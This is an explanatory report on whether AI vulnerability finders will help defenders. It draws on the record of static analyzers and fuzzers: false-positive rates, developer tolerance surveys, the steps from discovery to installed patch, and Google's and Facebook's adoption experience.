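# AI Vulnerability Finders and the Adoption Record of Earlier Bug-Finding Tools: Will Defenders Benefit?

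## The tools, and the steps from a flaw to a protected user

Some software mistakes let an outsider steal data from a machine, take control of it or shut it down. Programmers have had automatic tools for finding such mistakes for decades. The two main kinds, static analyzers and fuzzers, found many real flaws, but developers ignored many of the warnings and never fixed many of the flaws. Since about 2024, programmers have also had AI vulnerability finders. These are language models that search code for security flaws, usually working as agents that can run programs and act on the results. People disagree about whether these systems will make software users safer or mostly help attackers, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) leaves the question open.

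Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has put the hopeful view most strongly. In April 2026 it released a version of Firefox that fixed 271 vulnerabilities found by Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that attackers had an advantage because skilled people could find flaws that machines could not, and a patient attacker could spend months of expert labour on a single one. Once machines can find everything the experts can, Mozilla says, attackers gradually lose that advantage, and since "the defects are finite" defenders can hope to find them all. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic also expect defenders to come out ahead, by analogy with fuzzers. Fuzzers did help attackers find flaws faster, as people had feared, but they still became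 a standard part of defence. The researchers expect defenders to benefit "eventually", however, and warn of a rough transition.

Those who expect the opposite point to the earlier tools, whose findings piled up with people who had no time for them. They expect this to happen again, while attackers run the same models on the same code and exploit what they find. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, do not predict that attackers will win, but they argue that as flaws become easier to find, the scarce resource becomes the labour of checking them and of preparing and shipping repairs. Some practitioners already speak of a "Vulnpocalypse". Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of the evidence on AI and vulnerabilities, trace the word to fears that maintainers cannot absorb the surge. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview,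 code owners had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities it had found, though that was early, and Anthropic was holding reports back until people had checked them.

Much of the disagreement is over whether defenders can patch flaws and get the patches to users quickly. If they can, the technology favours them, according to Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026).

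### One flaw, three tools

For example, a program that displays photographs might read a caption from each image file, where a number before the caption gives its length. The program reserves 256 bytes of memory, reads the number, and copies that many bytes from the file into that space. The programmer forgot to add a line checking that the number is no larger than 256. Ordinary captions are a few dozen bytes long, so the program works for years. But a 300-byte caption makes it write 44 bytes past the end of the reserved space, overwriting whatever else the program keeps there.

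A static analyzer examines the code without running it. It can follow the length from the file to the copying instruction, find no comparison with 256 along the way, and print a warning that gives the developer little more than a line number and the name of the broken rule. It prints the same warning if the check exists in another function that it does not follow. A warning of a flaw that does not exist is called a false positive, and somebody has to read the code to find out whether the flaw is real.

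A fuzzer repeatedly runs the program on generated files, many of them real photographs with a few bytes changed, and watches for crashes. Eventually one file has a large number in the length field and the program crashes. The fuzzer returns that file, which leaves little doubt that something is wrong. Fuzzers miss flaws in code that the generated files never exercise, and Mozilla describes its own fuzzing coverage as uneven for this reason. Carlini and colleagues report a flaw similar to the missing length check in FFmpeg, a library that decodes video for nearly every major service. FFmpeg numbers the slices that make up a frame without any upper limit, but stores each number in a field that can hold only 65,536 different values, one of which also means "no slice here". A frame with 65,536 slices therefore makes the program write outside its memory. Real video uses only a few slices per frame,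 and fuzzers and human reviewers missed the flaw for sixteen years.

An AI vulnerability finder can read code and run it. With the photo viewer, it would pick out the suspicious copy, build a file with an oversized caption, and open the file to test for a crash. It would then return a written report with the crashing file, steps to reproduce the crash, and sometimes a draft repair. Reviewers confirm roughly nine in ten reports from the best systems of 2026. The share of a tool's reports that prove correct is called its precision. A tool with perfect precision may still have missed most of the flaws. Lbath and colleagues chose precision as their measure because a recipient can check every report, whereas nobody knows how many flaws in real software a tool has missed.

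The missing check is a bug, a mistake in the code. It is also a vulnerability, a bug that an attacker can use to break a security promise, because photographs arrive from strangers and opening one is supposed to be safe. Most bugs are not vulnerabilities. The same mistake would probably be just a bug in a routine that reads only a settings file written by the program itself.

### From the report to the user's machine

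A good report doesn't protect anyone by itself. CERT/CC, which has coordinated the handling of vulnerabilities since 1988, lists six phases from discovery to a protected machine in *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. Treating reporting as part of finding leaves five steps: finding, triage, fix, release and installation. Different people do each step.

The person who runs the tool and finds a flaw may work for the code owner (the company or project that can change and release the code) or be an outsider. Outsiders usually follow coordinated disclosure: they tell the code owner privately and withhold the details for a fixed period, often 90 days, so that a repair can be ready when the flaw becomes public. CERT/CC's *CERT Guide to CVD* explains that public knowledge of a flaw can help attackers while the people running the software have no remedy. This arrangement assumes that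 other people are unlikely to find the same flaw during that period. Lbath and colleagues cite an older estimate that other people rediscovered only about 5.7% of privately held vulnerabilities in a year. In October 2026, however, three parties reported the same flaw in the PHP programming language within six weeks, and exploitation attempts began before the agreed period of secrecy ended.

Triage means deciding whether a report is real, whether it is a security matter and how urgent it is. A company's security team usually does this, while in an open-source project the job falls to a maintainer, a person who reviews changes and releases the software, often unpaid. Pesoli and colleagues separate a candidate report from an accepted vulnerability, and an accepted vulnerability from one with a credible path to attack, since an input that crashes a program is often useless to an attacker. The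 44 stray bytes in the photo viewer matter much more if they overwrite data that controls what the program does next than if they land on unused memory. Carlini and colleagues thought their FFmpeg flaw would be hard to turn into a working attack.

Pesoli and colleagues also calculate the cost of a repair. They add the costs of generating candidates, validating them, preparing the repair and getting it through the maintainer's review and release, then divide by the number of genuine candidates. AI can bring the cost of generating candidates close to zero and still leave most of the total. If a model produces 100 candidates for free, half of them are genuine, and each candidate takes two hours to check, then finding the 50 genuine flaws takes 200 hours, or four hours per flaw, before anyone starts a repair. Attaching a file that crashes the program shortens the checking, which is one reason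 an AI report may fare better than an analyzer's warning.

The code owner's programmers write the fix and may start from the finder's draft. If the photo viewer copies captions in two places, and the programmers make only one of them reject captions longer than 256 bytes, the fix may stop the reporter's test file but leave the other place open to attack. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, looked for this kind of failure in repairs by AI agents. In 92 of the 524 test intervals in which the original exploit had stopped working, another exploit succeeded. Some of those intervals fell while an agent was still working, so the result is not a failure rate for finished repairs. People also write incomplete fixes. In a study that Lbath and colleagues cite, about 7% of 4,080 security fixes did not fully remove the flaw.

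Releasing the fix is a separate job. Somebody has to test the new version, build it for each system and publish it, usually with a notice describing the flaw. If the caption code is in a shared library, the makers of every product that includes the library have to adopt the new version and release their own update. Around this time the flaw normally gets a CVE record, an entry in the public international list of disclosed vulnerabilities. The record shows that the flaw is public, but not whether anyone has installed a fix.

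Someone else, such as a phone's owner or a hospital's IT department, then has to install the fix. The time between a fix becoming public and users installing it is called the patch gap. It is dangerous because anyone who compares the old code with the new can see which check was missing. Attacks in the patch gap differ from zero-day attacks. In the strict sense, a zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers first used before a fix was available. Carlini and colleagues use the word more loosely for any previously unknown vulnerability, as did headlines about the 271 Firefox flaws. A flaw that Mozilla fixes before any attacker uses it is not a zero-day in the strict sense.

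### Why the defender needs all five

Suppose that each of the five steps succeeds for 80% of the flaws that reach it. Of 100 flaws, about 33 end with a protected user (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). If finding improves to 100% and the other steps stay at 80%, the number rises to about 41, and it cannot go higher unless another step improves. The gain is much larger if finding starts out as the weak step. Raising it from 20% to 100% increases the number from about 8 to 41.

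*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) models the hopeful view mathematically. If code contains N vulnerabilities, and the attacker finds A of them and the defender D, each at random, the attacker can expect to hold A × (N − D) / N that the defender has not found. With ten vulnerabilities, that number is 0.9 when each side finds one, 2.5 when each finds five, 1.6 when each finds eight, and zero when each finds all ten. More discovery by both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later. The model assumes that nobody adds new vulnerabilities in the meantime and that the two sides' finds are independent. If both sides' tools tend to find the same vulnerabilities, the defender does better than the formula implies.

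The formula also counts a flaw as closed the moment the defender discovers it, which leaves out the last four steps. If only a fraction f of the defender's discoveries end as an installed fix, the attacker can expect to hold A × (N − fD) / N usable flaws. With f at one quarter and both sides finding all ten flaws, the attacker holds 7.5 usable flaws instead of none. If f is one half or less, the attacker's total keeps growing as discovery improves on both sides, until both have found every flaw. The later decline that the optimists rely on appears only if more than half of the defender's discoveries end as an installed fix.

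Discovery can be the slow step, even when patching is fast. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models discovery and patching as a queue that has to keep up with growing attacker activity, and the slower of the two sets the limit. In its numerical example, AI speeds up both attack and defence. Patching becomes fast enough but discovery does not, so the number of exploits still grows without bound.

An attacker can succeed with one usable flaw on one unprotected machine, and can often choose the machine, whereas defenders have to complete the chain for every flaw in a program. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, imagines a strong defending agent that finds and closes a million weaknesses and a weak attacking agent that finds a thousand. The attacker still has a way in if even one of the thousand is missing from the million.

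Lohn also gives the counterargument that defenders put several barriers in the way. An intruder may have to get past a firewall, antivirus software and a monitor for odd behaviour, and one slip can end the attempt. Firefox runs each website in a closed-off process, so an attacker needs one flaw to take over the page and another to get out. In a photo viewer built that way, an attacker would need a second flaw besides the missing length check. Some flaws are enough on their own, such as Heartbleed, a flaw in web server software that let attackers read other users' private data. But "one usable flaw" sometimes means a short chain of flaws, and repairing any one of them stops that attack.

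### What would count as favouring defenders

Lohn argues that asking whether attackers or defenders are ahead is less useful than asking whether AI shifts the balance between them, since attackers could lose some of their advantage and still be ahead. By that standard, AI vulnerability finders favour defenders if fewer attacks succeed when both sides can use the tools than would succeed without them.

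The numbers of flaws found and CVE records published do not measure whether defenders are better off. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 CVE records for January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Such a rise could come from defenders clearing flaws out of old code, or from a surge of disclosures that users are slow to patch, which would give attackers more flaws to try. *Are Cyber Defenders Winning?* (Healey and Jain, 2025) makes the same point about zero-days. Google counted 97 used in attacks in 2023, over 50% more than the year before. That number alone does not show whether defenders were doing better or worse, because quick patching might have forced attackers to keep buying new flaws.

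Healey and Jain therefore track threats, vulnerabilities and consequences separately, and argue that progress on the first two matters little if consequences do not improve as well. In their data, several measures of software security had improved over the preceding years, but the median loss from an incident was about 15 times what it had been in 2008.

The test is hard to apply because nobody can observe what would have happened without AI vulnerability finders. Successful attacks could rise because there is more software to attack or more money in ransom, even though the tools might have prevented some. Evidence from the separate steps helps, since a tool is unlikely to have prevented attacks through flaws that nobody fixed. The answer may also differ between defenders. In the figures that Healey and Jain collected, the largest companies had become a third less likely to suffer an incident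 since 2008, while small businesses had become twice as likely.

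## False alarms and how many developers will tolerate

Developers complain about false positives more than about anything else in static analyzers. *On Improving the Adoption, Usability, and Retention of Static Application Security Testing* (2026), a literature review, found this complaint in over two-thirds of the papers it covered, nearly twice as many as the next most common complaint, poor output. Studies cited in *Memoir* (2026) found that often more than half of the warnings on real projects are false. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) found that 328 of 433 warnings (76%) from the Chinese technology company Tencent's own analyzer were false. The researchers estimate that the real share is above 90%, because they had to exclude many false warnings whose surrounding code they could not get.

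### Why rare flaws make false alarms common

Part of the reason is that most code is sound. Suppose a large program has 100,000 places that need a length check, and the check is missing in 100 of them. An analyzer that detects 80% of the flawed places and wrongly flags 1% of the 99,900 sound ones would print 80 true warnings and 999 false ones. A developer would have to read all 1,079 warnings, of which about 7% are correct.

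The general formula is:

precision = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of places that are flawed, d is the detection rate (the share of flawed places that the analyzer flags), and f is the false alarm rate (the share of sound places that it flags). In the example, p is 0.001, d is 0.8 and f is 0.01.

Even if the analyzer found all 100 flaws, its precision would rise only to about 9%. The false alarm rate matters far more. To reach 90% precision, the analyzer could give only about nine false warnings along with its 80 true ones, which is a false alarm rate of about 0.009%, or one in roughly 11,000 sound places.

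Precision also falls as the code improves. Once programmers have fixed 90 of the 100 flaws, the same analyzer finds eight of the remaining ten and still prints about 1,000 false warnings, so fewer than 1% of its warnings are correct. Developers can put dismissed warnings on an ignore list to avoid rereading them, but new code produces new false warnings.

People often overlook this effect, a mistake called the base rate fallacy. *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024) warns of it in the automated inspection of structures, where damage is rare. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) applies the same calculation to defences against deception. If attacks become ten times rarer, a defence needs a tenth of the false alarm rate to keep roughly the same precision. One remedy it suggests is to check only high-value decisions. Similarly, software developers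 could run the analyzer only on code that handles files from untrusted sources, if flaws are more common there.

Another remedy is to check each warning a second time. In the example, a check that removed 99.1% of the false warnings and kept all the true ones would raise precision from 7% to 90%. An AI vulnerability finder applies this kind of check when it tries to build a file that crashes the program for each suspected bug. Models that judge one function at a time do much worse. In *SBVUL* (2026), where half the functions had already been fixed, current models were right about only 9% to 14% of the statements they flagged.

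The phrase "false positive rate" is confusing because some writers use it for the share of sound places that a tool flags, and others for the share of warnings that are false. In the example, the first is 1% and the second is 93%. The limits practitioners have stated refer to the share of warnings that are false.

### Correct warnings that developers dismiss

Even a correct warning does no good if the developer ignores it. *Tricorder* (Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, 2015), a paper on Google's system for running analyzers, therefore uses the term "effective false positive" for any warning that the developer chooses not to act on, whether or not the flaw exists.

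A technically wrong warning can still prompt a useful change. One of Google's checks for Java programs flags a vaguely named method for searching a table, because programmers often think it searches the keys when it searches the values. The warning is wrong when a programmer did mean to search the values, but if they switch to the more clearly named method anyway, it is not an effective false positive.

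The opposite case, in which developers mistake a correct warning for a false alarm, matters more for security. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018) describes another Google check, which flagged calls that passed too many arguments to a text-formatting function. About once a week a developer complained that the warning was wrong, since the number of placeholders in the text matched the number of arguments. The warning was right every time, because the function accepted only one kind of placeholder and the developers had used others. The complaints stopped after the team added this explanation to the message.

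Better wording does not always solve the problem. Programmers often told Coverity, a company that turned a university research tool into a commercial analyzer, that real memory errors it had found in their code were false positives. Some wrongly insisted that the C language standard lets a program write one element past the end of an array. They would presumably also have dismissed a warning about the photo viewer's missing length check, at least for a caption one byte too long.

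Coverity responded by dropping some analyses whose reports were too hard to understand. For many years it did not look for concurrency errors, which occur when parts of a program running at the same time interfere with each other. These errors were hard to explain to many customers, though not especially hard to find. The company instead used its most sophisticated analysis to suppress false warnings, since customers would not need the suppressed warnings explained to them.

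The gap between technical and effective false positives can be very wide. Coverity aimed to keep technical false positives below 20% for its established checks. But *How Do Developers Act on Static Analysis Alerts?* (2019) traced Coverity warnings through the histories of several software projects and found that developers had acted on only 27% to 50% of them, with a median of 37%. In the median project, nearly two-thirds of the warnings were therefore effective false positives. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019) reports a more extreme case. The team behind Infer, one of the company's analyzers, thought it had brought false positives below 20%, but when it assigned 20 to 30 of the warnings to developers, they fixed almost none. Infer did far better once Facebook changed when developers saw its warnings.

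A high effective false positive rate is weak evidence that a tool is inaccurate, because its warnings may be correct but badly worded, badly timed or about flaws nobody considers worth fixing. *Long term static analysis rule quality monitoring using true negatives*, a paper from Amazon, argues for also counting the places where a rule correctly raises no warning, because fix rates and developers' comments don't provide that information.

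### Where the stated limits come from

Google's limits on false alarms depend on where a warning appears. A check that stops a program from building must have no effective false positives, because a single mistake would block a developer whose code is fine. Checks that comment on a proposed change during code review must keep their rate of effective false positives under 10%. Google's engineers first picked that limit somewhat arbitrarily.

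Sadowski and colleagues explain how Google enforces the code review limit. Before a new check goes live, its developers run it on existing code and inspect a sample of the warnings by hand. Once it is live, Google counts three kinds of clicks: a developer marking a warning "not useful", a reviewer asking for a fix, and the person who wrote the change applying a suggested fix. The rate is the share of these clicks that are "not useful". At 10% the check goes on probation, and above 25% Google may switch it off at once.

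The rate of "not useful" clicks is narrower than the definition of an effective false positive, because it leaves out warnings that developers read and silently ignore. Sadowski and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the clicks as a signal of "developer annoyance". On an average day the system produced about 93,000 findings. Developers clicked "not useful" on 48 of them, and reviewers asked for fixes to 716. Developers never saw most of the rest, because the system hid findings on lines that the change did not touch, and Google could not tell how many they did see. Google does well by the click rate, which later stood just below 5% overall.

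The 10% limit also applies mostly to minor findings. About 79,000 of the 93,000 daily findings concerned coding style, and missing a style problem does little harm. The limit therefore doesn't show how many false alarms Google would accept in a search for vulnerabilities.

Coverity's figures come from selling and supporting a product. Its engineers found that once more than 30% of warnings were false, people tended to ignore the tool, and true warnings got lost among the false ones. The 30% figure was a judgment from experience, not the result of an experiment. Coverity aimed for less than 20%. Its warnings covered a whole program and went to a customer's development team, often during a trial that would decide whether the customer bought the tool, so Coverity had a commercial reason to avoid annoying the developers.

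For *What Developers Want and Need from Program Analysis*, Christakis and Bird (2016) invited 2,000 randomly chosen Microsoft developers to take a survey, and 375 replied. Ninety percent would tolerate a tool if 5% of its warnings were false, but only 47% would tolerate 15%, and 24% would tolerate 20%. Christakis and Bird advise tool designers to aim for no more than 15% to 20%, which looks generous, since more than half of their respondents would reject a tool at 15%. The survey covered program analyzers in general, not just security tools, and recorded what developers at one company said they would tolerate. In practice, they might tolerate more or less.

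The order in which false alarms arrive also matters, and a single precision figure doesn't show it. Coverity's engineers noticed that people tended to dismiss the whole tool if the first few warnings, perhaps only three, were false. If false alarms are scattered at random, the chance that the first three warnings are all false is under 1% at 80% precision, one in eight at 50%, and about four in five at the 7% of the worked example. The real chance is probably higher, because false alarms come in clusters. An analyzer that fails to recognise one common safety check will raise a false alarm wherever programmers use it.

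A developer who expects false alarms is more likely to dismiss a complicated true warning, which lowers trust in the tool further and makes the next dismissal easier. Coverity saw this cycle start even with correct warnings that people had misunderstood. For this reason, it gave up its hope that better technology could eliminate false positives.

Google first showed developers only high-confidence results, and the trust this built let it later offer noisier checks as an option. Users worried that one of these checks, which suggests ways to make Java code more readable, would be a nuisance, but they eventually asked for more of its results.

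### What a quiet tool misses

It is easy to reduce an analyzer's false alarms by having it report only what it can establish with near certainty, but it then misses more flaws. In the photo viewer, the caption's length might pass through several functions between the file and the copying instruction, and any of them could contain the check. An analyzer that ignores such long routes avoids many false alarms but misses this flaw. Facebook's engineers found that, for some categories of bugs their developers had fixed, including security issues, over half involved a path through more than one function. Google's engineers similarly acknowledge, about their strictest setting, that many problems a tool cannot always detect correctly are still serious.

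The same trade-off applies to language models. The detector in *Recall Without Discrimination* (2026) missed only 18 of 100 vulnerable samples, but it had a false alarm rate of 85%, largely because it could not distinguish vulnerable code from the repaired version when the repair was a single added check.

*RealVuln* (2026), a benchmark of security scanners, argues that people have misinterpreted the 30% figure, which describes when developers lose patience and has little to do with security. It compares a tool that has a 30% false positive rate and finds 90% of flaws with one that has a 5% rate and finds 25%. If these rates are the share of warnings that are false, then in a program with 100 flaws the noisier tool finds 65 more flaws and raises about 37 more false alarms. Most security engineers would probably prefer the noisier tool. But if false alarms lead developers to act on fewer than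 about 28% of its true warnings, while they act on all of the quieter tool's, the quieter tool gets more flaws fixed.

In Christakis and Bird's survey of Microsoft developers, false positives ranked third among the things that made analyzers painful to use, after unwanted default rules and bad warning messages. Missed flaws ranked near the bottom. But when developers had to choose, they split almost evenly, with 49.3% preferring fewer false positives even if the tool missed real issues, and 50.7% preferring to find more issues and put up with the false alarms. Developers rarely think of missed flaws as a pain because they don't see them until an attacker or a customer finds them, whereas false alarms take time to investigate.

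### Why security work tolerates more noise

In *Rising Tolerance For Static Analysis False Positives?*, O'Callahan (2017) recalled that when he was a young researcher building analyzers, the accepted view was that nobody would use a tool with many false positives. He thought this had changed, at least in some fields. In *False negative*, Ami, Moran and colleagues (2023) found stronger evidence of the change in security testing. In interviews of about an hour each, they spoke to 20 practitioners whose products ranged from car sensors to banking software. Nearly all feared missed flaws more than false alarms. An engineer who worked on car sensors, where one bug had cost millions, said a false negative "is going to kill you" but would not have cared about ten false positives.

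Earlier researchers had proposed that no more than 20% of warnings should be false. Most of these interviewees would accept far more, and some would accept 80% or higher. A healthcare developer would accept five false positives to avoid one missed flaw, which means about 83% of warnings would be false. But one engineer had left a company after telling it that a tool with 80% false warnings was a waste of time. A developer of an open-source server had given up on commercial analyzers because every warning was false, but would have gone through 100 false ones if there had been real flaws among them. Developers' tolerance seems to depend on what they expect to find, which the percentage of false warnings alone does not measure.

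Many of the interviewees also disliked the idea of effective false positives, because it lets developers decide which warnings count as false. They said junior developers may not understand what an attacker could do with a flaw, and some developers would rather close a warning than deal with it. One added that a developer who has dismissed many similar warnings may dismiss a real one because it looks familiar, so a noisy tool can lead developers to miss flaws it has found. To guard against this, Tencent has a second reviewer recheck every warning that a developer has marked as false. Since at least three-quarters of the warnings are false, most have to be read twice.

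Ami and colleagues acknowledge that twenty interviews cannot establish how common these views are. Sixteen of the 20 participants came through the researchers' professional network, and people who agree to talk about security tools may care more about security than most. The participants' behaviour also didn't always match their stated fears. Only one had tested several analyzers against a set of known flaws before choosing, while the others mostly went by reputation, price, convenience or what management required. Most participants were developers rather than members of security teams, so the study is better evidence that people accept more false alarms when the subject is security than that security teams accept more false alarms than developers do.

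Facebook's practice is better evidence on that point. Zoncolan, its analyzer for security and privacy flaws, shows every alarm on the whole codebase to security engineers, who search and filter them as part of their job. Developers get automatic comments only from the most reliable categories of check, and a security engineer on duty looks at less certain alarms about new code before they hold up anyone's work. Google makes a similar exception for noisier analyses that have a dedicated clean-up team. In six months, Facebook prevented 211 severe flaws by checking changes as developers proposed them, and found another 122 through the full list that security engineers read. Some of the 122 may have been old flaws of a kind that the more reliable checks also cover. Even so, a company that showed developers only the most reliable warnings, and had nobody to read the rest, would probably have missed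 many of the 122.

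## Why developers left static analyzers unused

Facebook's developers ignored Infer's first warnings even though most were probably correct, so false alarms don't fully explain why developers ignored static analyzers. Most of the other obstacles involved how warnings reached people and what those people could do about them.

### How widely developers used them

Many open-source projects had an analyzer, but few relied on it. For *Analyzing the State of Static Analysis* (2016), Beller, Bholanath and colleagues searched the documentation and code of 122 popular projects and found signs of an analyzer in 59%. They also wrote to the projects' contributors. Of the 36 projects that replied, 28 used an analyzer, but most ran it only when a developer thought a change called for it. Thirteen refused new code that added warnings. Projects that use analyzers were probably more likely to reply, so these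 figures may be too high. *How Developers Engage with Static Analysis Tools in Different Contexts* (Palomba, 2019) also reports that 66% of projects defined how to use specific analyzers, but only 37% enforced their use for new contributions.

Those counts include tools that mainly check coding style. Analyzers that look for vulnerabilities seem to be less widely used. Bennett, Hall and colleagues (2024) screened 1,263 people, nearly all from a paid recruitment service, for *Do Developers Use Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools Straight Out of the Box?* They excluded 260 who claimed to have used tools that do not exist. Of the remaining 1,003, 20% had used a security analyzer, while 77% had looked for vulnerabilities by reading code.

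Even developers who monitored their warnings were slow to fix them. *How Do Developers Act on Static Analysis Alerts?* covers five large open-source projects, including Linux and Firefox, whose developers confirmed that they monitored Coverity's warnings. As the previous section noted, they acted on 27% to 50% of them. The median fixed warning had been in the code for 36 to 245 days, depending on the project, although a typical fix changed only about four lines of the affected file. Developers in only one of the five projects fixed warnings sooner when Coverity rated them severe. They paid more attention to their own judgement, and in three projects they were faster to fix warnings that they had marked as bugs themselves. In Firefox, for example, the median was 64 days for those warnings and 124 days for all fixed warnings.

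Some earlier studies found much lower fix rates. In one, researchers ran FindBugs, a free analyzer for Java programs, on past versions of 730 projects and found that developers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws it flagged. But most of those developers had probably never seen the warnings, so the figure is closer to measuring how often such flaws disappear when nobody points them out.

### Twenty interviews

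*Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (Johnson, Song and colleagues, 2013) is the best-known study of this question. The researchers interviewed 20 developers for about 40 to 60 minutes each. They first asked about the developers' experience with analyzers, including whether they had ever deliberately avoided one. Next, they watched the developers use an analyzer and asked them to think aloud. Participants who could not use their own workstations, mostly for confidentiality reasons, ran FindBugs on an open-source program instead. Finally, the researchers gave each participant a blank sheet of paper and asked for a better design. Six drew one, and the others described what they wanted.

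The researchers then sorted the participants' statements by topic and counted how many people had said something good or bad about each.

| Topic | Participants with praise | Participants with complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the results | 10 | 19 |
| Customisation | 3 | 17 |
| Fit with daily work | 7 | 15 |
| Output, including false positives | 7 | 14 |
| Support for teamwork | 7 | 9 |

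All 20 participants thought using analyzers was beneficial. More of them complained about understanding the results, customising the tools and fitting them into their daily work than about output, the topic that includes false positives. Some said that false positives and long lists would bother them less if the tools presented their results better. One, faced with a long list of FindBugs warnings and no context, called it "a bunch of junk to sift through". The counts do not show which complaint mattered most, because a developer could complain about the settings but give up the tool because of false positives.

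Sixteen of the 20 participants worked at one large company, so the complaints may partly reflect that company's tools and habits. The other four were graduate students with some industry experience. The study left out people who had never used an analyzer. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that they told participants the aims of the research beforehand, which may have encouraged the answers the researchers were looking for. Participants who ran FindBugs on someone else's program may have found the warnings harder to understand than they would have at work.

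Later evidence from companies and open-source projects supports many of the complaints, and adds some that the interviews barely touched.

### Barriers other than false alarms

Warnings often came too late. A programmer who has just written the photo viewer's caption code remembers where the length comes from and can add the missing check in a minute. Six months later, the same programmer has to work it out again and then change code that people have already tested and released. Google surveyed developers who had met the same kinds of problem either as an error that stopped their program from building or as a proposed repair to finished code. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* reports that developers who saw the build errors considered 74% of the problems real, compared with 21% for those who received the proposed repairs.

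Part of that difference is probably justified. By the time code is finished, testing and review have caught many of its serious errors, so the ones that remain tend to matter less. Google's engineers call this the "survivor effect". This effect is a poor guide to vulnerabilities, though, because ordinary use seldom triggers them. The photo viewer's flaw was still just as dangerous after years of ordinary captions that never triggered it.

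Late warnings also compete with a developer's other work. According to *Fix Fast* (2021), automated reports about merged code at Facebook usually arrive as tasks, and one engineer can easily have hundreds waiting. Warnings can come too early as well. Sadowski and colleagues describe tools that interrupted Google's developers while they were still experimenting with their code.

Many warnings were hard to understand. In a study by Johnson and colleagues, 19 of 20 participants said that analyzers often failed to explain what the problem was, why it mattered or what to do about it. Poor wording is easy to fix if someone reads users' complaints. For one of Google's analyzers, 75% of the bug reports that developers filed against it came from misreading its messages, and the people who wrote the analyzer responded by rewriting the text or linking to an explanation.

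The difficulty participants mentioned most often was the lack of a good automatic fix. One argued that a tool that can identify an error "should be able to tell me how to fix it". Others were wary of automatic fixes: one had to repair code by hand after an automated change went wrong, and another worried that a fix might alter what the program did. Typing the repair is unlikely to have been the main obstacle, since the Coverity fixes were so short. A suggested fix may help more by making the warning clear than by saving typing. At Google, developers looked at the suggested fixes from one major analyzer far more often than they applied them with a click, and Sadowski and colleagues think many then made the change in their own editor.

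Old code often had nobody responsible for it. In 2014, developers found a flaw dating from 1991 in the X server, which draws windows on many Unix and Linux machines. Much like the missing length check in the photo viewer, it let a font file with an unexpectedly long piece of text make the program write past the end of its reserved memory. On some systems, this could have given an ordinary user complete control of the machine. Witschey, Zielinska and colleagues (2015) point out in *Quantifying Developers' Adoption of Security Tools* that the free analyzer that found the flaw had existed since 2009, and that several older tools could have found it too. Apparently nobody had used them on that code before.

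The developer who has to act also gets little reward. Witschey and colleagues note that a security tool's benefit is usually that something bad does not happen. A developer who adds the length check loses time on other work, and if the check works, nobody notices. The researchers surveyed developers at 14 companies and on five mailing lists. Those who thought security was important were more likely to use security tools, but the strongest predictor of use was whether developers could see their peers using them.

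That result suggests that people copy their colleagues, but automatic scanning could also explain it. The survey counted developers as regular users if their company's systems scanned their code automatically. At such a company, every developer is a user and can see that their colleagues are too, even if nobody has influenced anyone. In addition, about a third of the responses came from mailing lists for users of security tools, which the researchers added because the first round had reached so few users.

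Developers needed no persuading to use an analyzer when its benefit was immediate. Facebook engineers wanted part of the company's Android app to run several tasks at once, but the change risked introducing errors across hundreds of components. They heard that the Infer team was working on a detector for such errors and asked for it before it was ready. The detector led to more than 2,500 fixes in the year to March 2018, according to *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook*.

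Developers wanted to adapt their analyzers but seldom changed the settings. Beller and colleagues examined 168,214 configuration files and found that more than 80% were never changed after they were created. In Bennett and colleagues' survey, 54% of the people who used security analyzers had not configured them. Some settings were hard to find, and one person Johnson and colleagues interviewed had to search the web for them. Others were too crude, so a developer who wanted to ignore one warning had to switch off a whole category. In *Challenges with Responding to Static Analysis Tool Alerts*, Imtiaz, Rahman and colleagues (2019) studied 280 questions about analyzer warnings on the programming help site Stack Overflow. The most common question was how to ignore or filter the warnings.

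Giving each developer their own settings did not solve the problem either. At Google, some developers who had been cleaning up warnings stopped using a tool when they saw teammates adding new code with the same faults. Google now lets projects, but not individual developers, choose which analyzers to use.

### How Google got developers to act

Google tried three times to get its developers to use FindBugs. In 2006 it began running the analyzer every night on all its Java code and listing the results on a central web page. FindBugs found hundreds of real bugs, but few developers visited the page. They had to leave their usual work to do so, and they could not easily tell new problems from old ones.

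A small team then went through the new warnings by hand and filed bug reports for the most important. In May 2009, Google also held a company-wide week for dealing with FindBugs warnings. Hundreds of engineers reviewed 3,954 of the 9,473 warnings and filed bug reports for 1,746. Even with the company's encouragement and time set aside, they fixed only 640, or 16% of those they reviewed. Many of the other warnings pointed to real bugs that nobody thought important enough to fix.

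The third attempt, which also failed, showed FindBugs warnings during code review, when a second developer reads a proposed change before it joins the shared code. The system sometimes presented old problems as new, and results could arrive late or out of date. Developers lost confidence because of warnings they did not want to act on. Each person could also filter the warnings, so two people working on the same change might see different ones. Google dropped the feature when it replaced its code review software in 2011. By 2014, only 35 developers ran FindBugs from the command line, 20 of them just once.

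The engineers who maintained Google's C++ compiler, the program that turns code into a runnable form, had more success by fixing violations themselves instead of handing developers a list. When they added a new check, they first repaired every existing violation in the company's code, then made the compiler reject new ones, because developers ignored warnings. Another team did the same for Java. It generated the repairs automatically, split them into small changes and sent each to the people responsible for that code, who eventually approved them all. In a survey of developers who had received such repairs, 57% were happy about it, 41% were neutral and 2% objected.

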